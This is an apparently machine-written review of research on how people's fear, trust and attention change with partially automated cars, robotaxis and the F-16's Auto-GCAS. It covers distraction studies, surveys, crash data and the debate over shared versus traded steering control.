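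A smooth ride may reassure passengers, but riding can also give them something to fear. *A cross-country comparison* describes a Swiss study of 957 shuttle passengers, who generally rated comfort and safety very positively but mentioned sudden braking as a cause of discomfort. The passengers answered after travelling, so their ratings don't show whether they felt safer than before the ride.

### Fighter pilots and automatic ground collision avoidance

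The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of an F-16 from the pilot when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and gives control back. Earlier systems mostly gave warnings, which are useless to an unconscious pilot.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the system's developers decided when it should step in. Test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers used these flights to find how late the system had to act so that pilots would not consider it a nuisance. In most flights, then, an alert pilot should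 pull up before the system acts.

Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted or distrusted Auto-GCAS. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it matched their training. A 5 g pull-up would frighten most passengers, but these pilots already knew what it felt like, so familiarity with a manoeuvre may matter more than how gentle it is.

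The system entered service in September 2014. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes plans for a four-year field study of how operational pilots' trust would develop, with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results, from interviews with F-16 pilots. Pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism. Their trust depended partly on its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved. They also tended to blame faults on hardware, which may have protected the system's overall reputation.

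Pilots' opinions may have changed very quickly. The pilots' association AOPA quotes Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on the system, as saying there was "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of its introduction, though this is a developer's impression rather than a measurement. It would be hard to attribute such a fast change to pilots being rescued themselves, since the system is meant to act only in rare emergencies. They may instead have been reassured by ordinary flights in which it did nothing, or by other pilots' stories.

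The field study was about trust, so it can't show whether fear faded. A pilot could come to value Auto-GCAS because it saved a colleague and still hate the thought of an aircraft taking over. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It reviews more than 200 hours of flight tests from 2021 to 2023 to examine how trust forms and declines.

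### Nervous people in Level 2 cars

Some people may start out more afraid because of their personality. Nordhoff and colleagues surveyed Level 2 users online and analysed 628 responses. People who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency to be nervous and handle stress badly, felt less safe in their cars. With the other factors in the model held equal, someone one standard deviation higher in neuroticism felt 0.41 standard deviations less safe (standardised coefficient −0.41).

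Neuroticism also had a weaker link to trust, with a coefficient of −0.18. In their conclusion, Nordhoff and colleagues write both that neuroticism was not related to trust and that it had a negative effect, but their results support the second statement. The model that produced these coefficients missed three of the four thresholds they had set for good fit, but the simple correlations show the same pattern, at −0.35 for felt safety and −0.12 for trust.

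Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. People reported whether they got nervous easily on the neuroticism scale, and whether they felt anxious or relaxed in the car on the felt-safety scale. Someone who is nervous everywhere would score high on the first and low on the second, even if the car didn't make them any more nervous.

In the survey, higher mileage was associated with greater trust but not with feeling safer (the coefficient was −0.004). Mileage is only a rough measure of exposure to automation, because it includes kilometres driven by hand.

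Trust predicted how often people used the automation, but how safe they felt was not a significant predictor. Fear may still affect use. Nordhoff and colleagues excluded people who used the automation less than once a month, which left out any owner too scared to switch it on.

Some users felt safe but were still reluctant to use the automation. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* analyses a larger group from the same survey. In that group, 87 percent agreed that they felt safe most of the time, but 27 percent sometimes hesitated to activate the automation and 41 percent were sometimes unwilling to hand over control.

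### What public surveys can show

AAA has surveyed Americans about self-driving cars every year since 2016, when 75 percent of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in one (Automotive Fleet, *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). Fear has not fallen steadily since. *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (Insurance Journal, 2018) reported a rise from 63 to 73 percent. The figure was down to 55 percent by 2022, but rose to 68 percent in 2023 (Automotive Fleet, *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*) and was 66 percent in 2024 (CollisionWeek, *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists*, 2024).

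In January 2025, 61 percent were afraid, 26 percent were unsure and 13 percent would trust the car, according to InsideEVs. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* gives a sample of 888 drivers and a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. If the 2024 survey had a similar margin, the five-point fall could be due to chance.

Each of these surveys measures the population at one point in time, so a change from year to year doesn't show that experience made anyone more or less afraid. News can change the answers of people who have never been near a self-driving car. AAA suggested in 2019 that publicised incidents may have contributed to the fear.

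Very few people have had the relevant experience. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. If 66 percent of people were afraid, and 5 percent of the population then took a ride that removed any fear they had, the national figure would fall only to 62.7 percent. A survey the size of AAA's could easily miss a drop that small.

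*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) found that drivers came to trust Level 2 systems more and to think them safer. Over the same years, they became more comfortable with fully automated trains but less comfortable with robotaxis. The researchers kept only one response per household, so they did not follow the same people from year to year. They also included only drivers who had some familiarity with vehicle automation, and that group may have changed as the technology spread.

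#### Riders and non-riders

In the Pew survey, 40 percent of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5 percent of people who had not. People who were already comfortable are more likely to take a ride, so the difference doesn't show that riding made them comfortable.

This could explain the entire difference. Imagine 2,000 people who have never been in a driverless car, 135 of whom would be very comfortable in one. Then 40 of those 135 take a ride, as do 60 of the other 1,865, and nobody changes their mind. Of the 100 riders, 40 percent are very comfortable, compared with 95 of the 1,900 non-riders, or 5 percent. Pew found the same percentages, and the overall share also matches Pew's 7 percent.

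Riding may well have reassured some of the people in the survey. Researchers could test this by offering free rides to volunteers chosen at random and measuring fear before and after the rides, both in those who rode and in those still waiting. Repeating the measurement after several rides, and again months later, would show whether any reduction lasts.

### When fear protects and when it leads to disuse

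Whether fear is useful depends partly on what the person has to do. A Level 2 driver has to notice the car's mistakes, so a little nervousness can help if it keeps their eyes on the road. A robotaxi passenger has nothing to monitor. If fear makes that passenger choose a more dangerous way to travel, it has led to disuse. Avoiding the robotaxi is sensible, though, if it is the more dangerous option.

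Auto-GCAS is unusual because it matters most when the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. A pilot who turns it off out of fear loses its protection when they can't protect themselves. Some caution is still useful, since Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively.

In a car, fear often prompts the driver to take over. One user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* recalled his passenger telling him, after he intervened, "Yeah, it would have turned, but it looked scary." Even if the takeover was unnecessary, it may still have been the right decision. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary takeover, intervening is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 10,000, even if the car would nearly always manage by itself.

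A driver who intervenes never finds out what the car would have done, much like the milk-plant operators who switched a pump to manual. Drivers can't safely wait to find out, so one who fears how the car handles a particular junction may stay afraid for as long as they keep intervening there.

Fear is also a poor guide to danger. In the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, people felt safer when their cars accelerated and slowed smoothly. But a car may brake hard because it has correctly detected a child, and this could frighten its driver into switching the system off. Another car may drive smoothly towards an obstacle it has missed, giving its driver no reason for alarm until it is nearly too late.

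## How drivers' attention changes over weeks of partial automation

A driver who stops being nervous in a partially automated car may also stop watching the road. Several research teams have filmed people using such cars for weeks at a time to see whether this happens. In most of these studies, drivers did more things unrelated to driving as time went on. The studies' findings differ on how soon this starts and how much of it the automation causes.

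### Behavioural adaptation and its rival explanations

Researchers call such changes behavioural adaptation. *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur* (Metz, Wörle and colleagues, 2020) quotes the usual definition, which covers behaviours that may follow a change to the road, vehicle or user and that "were not intended by the initiators of the change". For example, when researchers gave drivers a system that warned them of the end of a traffic jam, the drivers increased their top speed and spent more time on a second task.

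One explanation is risk compensation, in which people offset some of a safety improvement by taking more risks. In its strictest version, risk homeostasis, each driver has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it. Suppose a driver looks at a phone for two minutes an hour and thinks that automation has halved the danger of each look. Under risk homeostasis, they would now look for four minutes an hour. If automation has really cut the danger of each look by only a tenth, the total danger from looking at the phone will rise by 80 percent.

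Boredom is another possible cause. Steering and keeping a distance occupy a driver, and without these tasks some people pick up a phone just to stay alert. A third explanation is that drivers see the car cope with one bend after another and conclude that it doesn't need much watching. Finally, drivers may be making a rational choice to use the attention the car has freed for something else when the road is quiet.

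These explanations lead to different predictions. Boredom should cause the most distraction on monotonous roads, even for someone new to the car. Learned confidence should make distraction grow with experience and shrink after a bad surprise. If drivers use their attention rationally, they should look up when the traffic gets complicated. More than one may apply to the same person, since a bored driver might need some confidence in the car before opening a laptop.

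### Four weeks in a Volvo

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US road-safety organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent two Volvo S90s to drivers around Boston. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed 29 of these drivers, who each had a car for four weeks. They could drive by hand, use adaptive cruise control alone, or switch on Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also steers but requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

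Analysts watched the video and noted when drivers were doing "visual-manual" activities, such as handling a phone, using the car's screen, eating or grooming. The analysis covered only driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads. The table shows the percentage of time drivers spent on these activities and how many hours each group used Pilot Assist in the footage.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, first and second half |
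|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 18.0 and 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand. By the last two weeks, the share of time they were distracted with it on had more than tripled and was higher than when they drove by hand. From the start, drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist on, roughly twice as much as when they drove by hand.

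#### How much the numbers can bear

Groups A and B hardly used the system during the four weeks. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined 36 minutes (0.6 hours). The 24.7 percent in the table is therefore about nine minutes of distraction, nearly all of it eating, drinking, grooming or handling objects, and one driver eating breakfast on the way to work could account for much of it.

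The statistical estimates are correspondingly imprecise. Reagan and colleagues compared the odds of distraction, which are the time spent distracted divided by the time spent undistracted. With Pilot Assist, group A's estimated odds were 3.28 times as high in the second half as in the first, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.96 to 11.2, which includes no change. Group B's odds rose by a factor of 4.37, with an interval from 1.20 to 15.8, so the increase could be small or very large.

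In the last two weeks, only group B was clearly more distracted overall with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand. The odds of having both hands off the steering wheel were about 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it in group A and 8 times as high in group C, though this still happened only 6.2 and 2.0 percent of the time. Group B's drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel.

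Distraction while driving by hand also rose significantly in groups A and C, which Pilot Assist can't directly explain. The drivers may have been getting used to a borrowed car or forgetting about the cameras.

#### Why group C was different

Group C differed from the others in several ways. Volvo dealers had installed two software updates before these drivers got the cars. The first, which group B also had, kept the steering active on more stretches of road, and the second made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. In training, groups A and B heard mainly about the system's limits, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher use it first. The researchers had also started recruiting people who drove at least 100 miles a week on highways.

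Reagan said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that the team could not be sure whether the software explained the differences. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues suggest in the published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may have led to distraction sooner.

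The hours of use fit this suggestion. Group C drivers averaged two hours of Pilot Assist use in the first two weeks, while group A drivers averaged 16 minutes in the whole month. If attention depends on hours of use rather than days, group C's drivers could have gone through the same change within a few days, and a comparison of two-week periods would have missed it. But group C had only nine people, so one or two who were always on their phones could also have raised its average distraction. Plotting each driver's distraction against hours of use would help separate these possibilities.

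### A month with Tesla's attention reminders

The month-long Tesla study by Mueller and colleagues, with 14 drivers new to partial automation, gives a clearer picture of what drivers learn. If the car's Level 2 system, Autopilot, detected no turning force on the steering wheel for a while, it went through up to four stages:

1. a small grey icon, a written message and a flashing blue light, without sound
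2. a red icon, faster flashing and a short tone
3. two short tones
4. a continuous tone, after which the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip

Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, Mueller and colleagues counted 3,858 of these sequences, and 98 percent ended at the silent first stage. The number that ended there rose by 26 percent, from 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth. The number that went further fell by 64 percent, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles.

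Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. However, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so this decline may mostly show one person learning.

#### What the drivers had learned

Mueller and colleagues had suggested that this might happen. In earlier research, regular users found attention reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked being locked out. Drivers would therefore have reason to learn how long they could ignore the road before the warnings became serious, which should produce more first reminders and fewer escalations. Boredom or confidence alone would not obviously make escalations rarer.

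Drivers most often ended a reminder by nudging the steering wheel, occasionally with a knee, but they could also turn a small dial on the wheel. By the fourth week, drivers who let go of the wheel again after a reminder did so about a second sooner than in the first week.

The 26 percent increase probably understates how much drivers' behaviour changed. Drivers can get a reminder with a hand on the wheel, because the sensor may not register a hand that rests there without turning it. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of sequences in the first week, but only 43 percent by the fourth.

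Combining these percentages with the rates of first-stage reminders gives a rough estimate for each kind. Reminders with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles, while reminders with both hands off rose from about 52 to 189. Drivers seem to have become better at satisfying the sensor while holding the wheel, but they also let go much more often. (The estimate is rough because the researchers could not see the driver's hands in every video.)

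#### Where they were looking

The researchers also examined the time during each reminder and up to ten seconds before and after it. For reminders that did not escalate, the share of this time that drivers spent with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The shares spent on activities unrelated to driving and on looking down or over the shoulder were each 9 points higher.

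Drivers looked at the car's central display 8 points less, though, so the share of time they spent watching the road probably changed little. They had partly replaced looking at the display with looking at other things, such as food. That may still matter, because the display shows the car's speed and what Autopilot is doing.

These measurements cover only the moments around reminders, so they leave out any driver who reads messages but nudges the wheel often enough to avoid a reminder. The analysis also doesn't compare partial automation with driving by hand, so it can't show how much of the increase in distraction would have happened in any borrowed car.

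### Does the automation cause the distraction?

The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) describes a study in which thirty people with no experience of vehicle automation each took home one of five models of Level 2 car and commuted in it for six to eight weeks. The researchers filmed them under several control conditions to allow for differences in roads, weather and traffic.

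As the weeks passed, the cars gave more warnings and the drivers did more things unrelated to driving. But the increase in these activities did not differ significantly between driving with the automation on and off, so drivers may have become more comfortable multitasking in these cars in general. This fits the rise in distraction during manual driving in Volvo groups A and C, but not the fall in group B. With 30 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

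Before and after those weeks, participants also drove on the motorway while doing the Detection Response Task, a test of mental workload in which people respond to a simple signal. Slower responses suggest that driving is taking up more of their attention. Driving with the automation took more effort than driving without it, probably because people were supervising an unfamiliar machine. After six to eight weeks the effort had fallen, but only on the less demanding stretch of road.

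The early effort may explain why drivers in Volvo groups A and B were so rarely distracted when they first used Pilot Assist. The later fall in attention on easy roads is consistent with both boredom and the rational use of spare attention. Learned confidence is a weaker explanation, because drivers' trust in the automation did not appear to affect how attentive they said they were, although they did become more willing to let the car drive without close monitoring.

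Drivers used the automation more than 70 percent of the time throughout, but they used it less when driving was more demanding, which suggests they still judged when it was suitable.

### What experienced Tesla users say

None of these trials lasted longer than two months. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users who had been using Autopilot for an average of 27 months. Most also had FSD Beta, a Level 2 system that could drive on city streets but was still under development.

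Many said they had relaxed as Autopilot proved reliable:

- 63 described driving with one hand.
- 46 described taking their eyes off the road or otherwise failing to monitor the car.
- 21 described driving without hands, which some managed by hanging a weight on the wheel.
- 15 described letting their minds wander or nodding off.

One driver had gone 44 miles without looking up. Yet 47 people said that Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings, because they no longer had to concentrate on staying in the lane. The same driver might watch the surrounding traffic closely in a busy city and read emails on an empty road.

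The same people generally described FSD Beta as harder work. It made sudden mistakes, so they felt they had to watch it constantly, and one compared using it to babysitting. This resembles the 1993 flight-simulation experiments, in which people monitored a computer more closely if its reliability varied than if it stayed constant. It also fits the idea of learned confidence, since drivers had less reason to be confident in FSD Beta.

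Other differences could explain part of the contrast. Users had only eight months' experience with FSD Beta on average, so they might relax later. Tesla had also chosen some of them for their high safety scores, and had told them by email that the system might "do the wrong thing at the worst time".

The interviews can't show how common any of this is among Tesla owners, because Nordhoff and colleagues recruited through online Tesla communities and 91 percent of the participants were men. Participants also had to recall how they used to drive. One man said he took his eyes off the road for 15 to 20 seconds at a time to answer emails with Autopilot on, but he also said he used to read a newspaper on his phone while driving a Honda Civic. His habit began before he used Autopilot, though Autopilot may have made it safer or more frequent.

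### Repeated drives in Level 3 cars

Level 3 cars are designed to let drivers read a book, so reading one is not behavioural adaptation by the strict definition. These studies are still useful because they show how quickly people's attention shifts away from the road when no rule or warning keeps it there.

In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2019), 49 people made a simulated half-hour commute on five consecutive days. The car drove itself for about 20 minutes of each trip, and most participants used their phones during that time. They spent about a third of it looking at the road on the first day but less than a fifth on the last. On the fourth day, bad weather caused an emergency, and the car gave them ten seconds' warning to take over instead of the usual minute. Their trust did not fall, and it was highest the next day.

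Metz and colleagues found a similar change in 31 people who drove a simulated Level 3 car on six days. They compared the four ordinary drives and left out two long, monotonous ones. The time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 30 percent in the first session to 20 percent in the fourth, and was still 20 percent in the sixth. Activities that occupied their hands rose from 32 to 63 percent. Drivers had the system on about 90 percent of the time it was available, and this did not change significantly.

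People also looked at the road about 5 percentage points more while the car was overtaking than while it stayed in its lane, and this difference remained as their overall attention to the road declined. This is some evidence that they used their attention rationally, because they still looked up more when there was more to see.

In Metz and colleagues' study, drivers did more side activities as their trust grew, and they also reported feeling safer over the sessions. Metz and colleagues argue that the results fit risk homeostasis, in which drivers adjust their behaviour to keep their perceived risk constant. But in that case, the extra side activities should have cancelled out the feeling of greater safety. A looser form of risk compensation, in which people use up only part of the safety they think they have gained, fits the results better, as does learned confidence.

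#### Whether takeovers improve

The two studies' findings differ on whether drivers get better at taking back control. In the experiment by Large and colleagues, drivers on the first day drifted an average of more than two metres to the left within seconds of taking over, and had not returned to their lane ten seconds later. By the fourth and fifth days, they stayed in their lane. Metz and colleagues found no steady improvement in reaction times or in expert ratings of takeovers.

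The difference may come from practice with the simulator. Everyone in Metz and colleagues' experiment had already completed extensive simulator training, so they had less to learn about the steering. Their takeovers were also easy, with 15 seconds' warning and no very critical situations.

In a later simulator experiment, Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) compared Level 3 with Level 4, at which the car does not depend on the driver as a fallback. Over six sessions, 61 drivers changed where they directed their attention in much the same way at both levels. Only their reactions to requests to intervene changed differently between the levels. How much people watch the road may therefore depend only loosely on their formal responsibility.

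Wörle and Metz (2023) report that about half of the participants in a simulator study of repeated use slept at some point while the car was driving. Level 3 does not allow this, because a sleeping person cannot reliably take over in time. However, people in a simulator know they can't be hurt, so they may be more willing to sleep than they would be on a real motorway.

### Do drivers always become less attentive?

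Attention does not decline in every study. In the first simulator study by Nkusi and colleagues, where the car warned drivers about looking away, the share of time they spent looking away stayed steady. The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a British review of 59 studies of Level 2 systems, found lower attention than in manual driving but mixed results on drivers' engagement and workload. It calls for more studies that follow drivers over time.

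An older MIT paper, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, gives the most optimistic account. It examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, 8,729 of which involved a "tricky situation" such as a hazard or a difficult stretch of road. It concluded that drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning they anticipated or responded to these situations in time.

This finding may be compatible with the study by Mueller and colleagues, because the two studies sampled different moments. Attention reminders tend to go to drivers who are doing too little, while disengagements often happen when drivers have just noticed a problem. If a driver misses a hazard that Autopilot then handles by itself, there is no disengagement to examine. A driver could also be distracted on quiet stretches but alert on difficult ones, and so appear inattentive in one study and attentive in the other.

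### Crashes

IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, based mainly on BMW and Nissan cars from 2013 to 2019. Some simpler systems in the same cars seemed to help. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that insurance claims for damage to other vehicles were 8 percent lower for Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Adaptive cruise control and ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, did not reduce claims further.

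The BMW results were similar. According to Edmunds' *iihs finds automation does little to make your car safer*, a package with adaptive cruise control was associated with 25 percent fewer claims of this kind, and a more advanced package with lane centring showed almost the same reduction.

Insurance claims are an imprecise measure, because many come from low-speed bumps on roads where few people use partial automation. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the kinds the automation might prevent, such as running into the car in front. According to Automotive Fleet, she analysed motorways separately from other roads. A real benefit should appear mainly on motorways, where the systems are meant to be used. If cars with the system crash less on all roads, the difference may be due to the kind of people who buy them.

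Edmunds reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than those without, and 54 percent fewer if they also had adaptive cruise control. Crash rates were lower still in cars with partial automation, but IIHS did not conclude that the automation was responsible.

#### Why an effect would be hard to see

The crash records show which cars had the automation but not whether it was on, and it may have been off for most of the driving. In the Volvo trial, group A used Pilot Assist for 7 percent of its motorway driving and group C for 35 percent. Americans drive about a third of their miles on motorways and similar roads, so the system would be on for about 2 percent of all driving at group A's rate and 12 percent at group C's.

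If Pilot Assist halved the risk of a crash while it was on, and every mile were otherwise equally dangerous, total crashes would fall by about 1 percent for drivers like those in group A and 6 percent for those in group C. A benefit that small could be hard to detect, and so could an equally strong harmful effect. "Little evidence" of a benefit therefore does not show that distraction has made these cars more dangerous.

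#### Why more distraction need not mean more crashes

Looking away causes a crash only if something goes wrong at that moment and the car doesn't deal with it. Suppose a driver meets 100 hazards while driving by hand and is distracted during 12 of them. With automation on, the same driver is distracted during 25. If the car handles 60 percent of those 25 by itself, 10 remain, so the driver is safer than when driving by hand despite being distracted about twice as often. If the car handles only 40 percent, 15 remain and the driver is less safe.

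This leaves out hazards that the automation creates, such as steering towards a barrier. It also treats all distraction as equal. The visual-manual category in the Volvo trial includes both eating and typing on a phone, but a driver can eat while watching the road. Long glances away from the road are especially dangerous because they leave more time for a hazard to appear unseen. The shorter, more frequent lapses that Tesla drivers learned could be safer than a few long ones, but they could also become so frequent that drivers take in little of the road between them.

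## Acting together, taking turns and adapting to each other

In the trials of partial automation, drivers often did other things while the car was steering. One proposed remedy is to have driver and car turn the wheel together, so that the driver never hands over the steering completely. Robotics researchers working on a related problem build robots that help a person finish a movement and that adjust to how the person works. Some of these robots are also designed to change what the person does.

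### Two ways to combine commands

In haptic shared control, a person and a machine both apply force to the same control, so each can sense the other's input. If a lane-keeping system's motor pushes the steering wheel to the left, the driver can follow, hold the wheel still or turn it to the right, all without switching the system off. The steering wheel stays mechanically connected to the front wheels.

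De Winter and colleagues describe an accelerator pedal that works in the same way, turning the calculations behind adaptive cruise control into forces on the driver's foot.

The alternative is command blending, in which a computer mixes the two commands before anything moves:

final command = (1 − a) × human command + a × machine command

The value of *a* runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Suppose a driver turns the wheel 10 degrees left to avoid a pothole. The computer has not detected the pothole, and its command is 2 degrees right, which counts as −2.

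- If a is 0.25, the result is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−2), or 7 degrees to the left.
- If a is 0.75, the result is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−2), or 1 degree to the left.

To get the full 10 degrees, the driver would have to turn the wheel 14 degrees in the first case and 46 in the second. With blending alone, the driver can't feel this through the wheel, and the first sign of disagreement is that the car turns less than expected. With haptic shared control, the driver feels the motor resisting and can push harder straight away.

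### The debate over sharing and trading

The paper by de Winter and colleagues grew out of debates that the three researchers held in front of their students for about ten years. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for common ground. They start from six known problems with automation: poor awareness of the situation or of what the automation is doing, loss of skill, uneven workload, behavioural adaptation, misuse and disuse.

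Abbink blames these problems on the driver and the automation taking turns. A driver who never stops steering doesn't have to return to the task in an emergency, and can feel when the automation is reaching its limits. His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the sensors failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while all the drivers with ordinary automation left the road.

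De Winter replies that a complete sensor failure just before a bend is extremely bad luck, and that sharing control does little for a driver the rest of the time. On a narrow simulated road, drivers averaged 8.7 cm from the centre of the lane when steering by hand and 7.4 cm with haptic guidance. On a wider road, guidance reduced the distance from 23 cm to 14 or 16 cm, depending on its type. De Winter says a computer can do better without the driver if the aim is to stay near the centre.

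He also points to a simulator experiment in which the car had to swerve around a pedestrian. Using its results, he estimates how many collisions there would be in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly 99 percent of the time and into oncoming traffic 1 percent of the time. There would be 10 with full automation, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance, both of which let drivers resist a correct swerve as well as a wrong one.

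The full automation in that experiment disconnected the steering wheel, so the driver could not interfere, but a Level 2 driver has to correct the car's mistakes. The estimate is therefore a good argument for automatic emergency steering but a weak one for taking turns in everyday driving. Abbink wants to leave emergency systems out of the debate for a similar reason, as they act only when it is too late for the driver to act. De Winter accuses him of excluding the best counterexample.

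#### Problems that come with sharing

Haptic shared control can lead people to drive faster. In one simulator study, people drove at an average of 113.3 km/h with haptic steering guidance and 105.7 km/h without it, so they used some of the extra safety to gain speed. The study found that gradually weakening the guidance above a certain speed remedied this.

Conflicts are harder to remove. If the driver wants to change lanes and the computer calculates that the car should stay in its lane, they push the wheel in opposite directions. Software can try to predict what the driver wants, but it will sometimes be wrong. In a 2017 study of cars on the market, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because they found it uncomfortable. Drivers who dislike the pushing may switch the system off, which is disuse if the system would have helped them.

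Sharing control can also leave drivers unsure whether the system is on. When a driver happens to follow the computer's chosen path closely, the motor has almost nothing to correct, and its force may be too weak to feel.

Petermeijer adds a test-track study that compared traded and shared control using the same automation, which guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked car. With traded control, drivers turned the automation off when they took over. With shared control, they could steer away while it stayed on, but they had to push against the motor. Drivers preferred shared control, although both experiences were probably annoying.

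He is less convinced that holding the wheel keeps people attentive. He suggests that after long use a driver might be "hands-on" but "mind-off". The main argument for sharing control is that it keeps drivers attentive, but there is little evidence either way.

De Winter and colleagues hypothesise that whether a driver and an automated car should take turns or share control depends on the road. On a motorway, a capable car can warn the driver well before it needs help, so taking turns works. On more complex roads, where the automation's limits are hard to predict, sharing control lets the driver correct mistakes as they happen. In a crowded city centre, the driver may have to drive manually. They expect the boundaries between these cases to move as the technology improves.

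De Winter and colleagues cite a review that found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a Level 3 car, but only a few studies that directly compared sharing control with trading it. Most of the evidence also comes from simulators. It shows how drivers respond to a push on the wheel, but not whether they still pay attention to such pushes after six months.

### What happens when the guidance stops

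People may come to depend on a guiding force and perform worse without it. De Winter bases this concern on the guidance hypothesis from research on motor learning. According to a 2010 paper by Marchal-Crespo and colleagues, several studies have found that physically guiding people's movements doesn't help them learn and may even make learning harder.

He goes further, suggesting that haptic shared control could be worse for drivers in the long run than traded control, because they would keep switching between manual driving and a car whose steering feels different. He calls the opposite view, that sharing does less damage to skill, "entirely speculative", but his own prediction is no better supported. The guidance hypothesis concerns people who are learning a movement, and most drivers learned to steer long ago. The concern is greater for learners who have never driven without guidance.

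A short-lived after-effect is also different from a lasting loss of manual skill. In the pothole example, a driver who has got used to turning the wheel 14 degrees to get 10 will get 14 if the blending switches off. The car will swerve too far, but the driver may need only a few bends to readjust. With a haptic wheel, the error could go the other way, because someone who has let the motor do part of the work might push too gently when it stops.

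Researchers could distinguish an after-effect from a loss of skill by giving one group of drivers guidance for several weeks, then turning it off and comparing them with drivers who never had it. Worse steering would be an after-effect if it recovered within minutes. If the drivers still steered worse after hours of manual driving, they would probably have lost some skill.

### Cars that let the driver steer

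Car makers have taken different approaches to sharing steering with the driver. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 American owners who used partial automation at least sometimes. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept centring the car while the driver steered within the lane, which the researchers call cooperative steering. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped centring the car when the driver steered. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Tesla drivers had to turn the system back on afterwards, while Super Cruise could resume once the driver had returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering.

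The owners watched three videos filmed from a car like their own with the automation on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup truck that was towing a trailer very close to the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. The table shows the percentage of owners who gave each answer.

| Owners | Would steer to one side with the system on (clear road, steady pickup, weaving pickup) | Would have no hands on the wheel (same order) | Would steer to one side on the clear road without the system |
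|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 11, 27, 33 | 7, 8, 9 | 16 |
| General Motors | 16, 33, 33 | 9, 10, 11 | 19 |
| Ford | 22, 39, 44 | 11, 7, 7 | 27 |
| Nissan | 22, 37, 41 | 4, 4, 3 | 29 |

After statistical adjustments, owners of cooperative systems were 36 percent more likely than the others to say they would steer to one side on the clear road, 26 percent more likely beside the steady pickup and 29 percent more likely beside the weaving one. They were also 40 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup, and 48 percent less likely beside the weaving one. On the clear road, the two groups hardly differed in whether they said they would keep their hands off.

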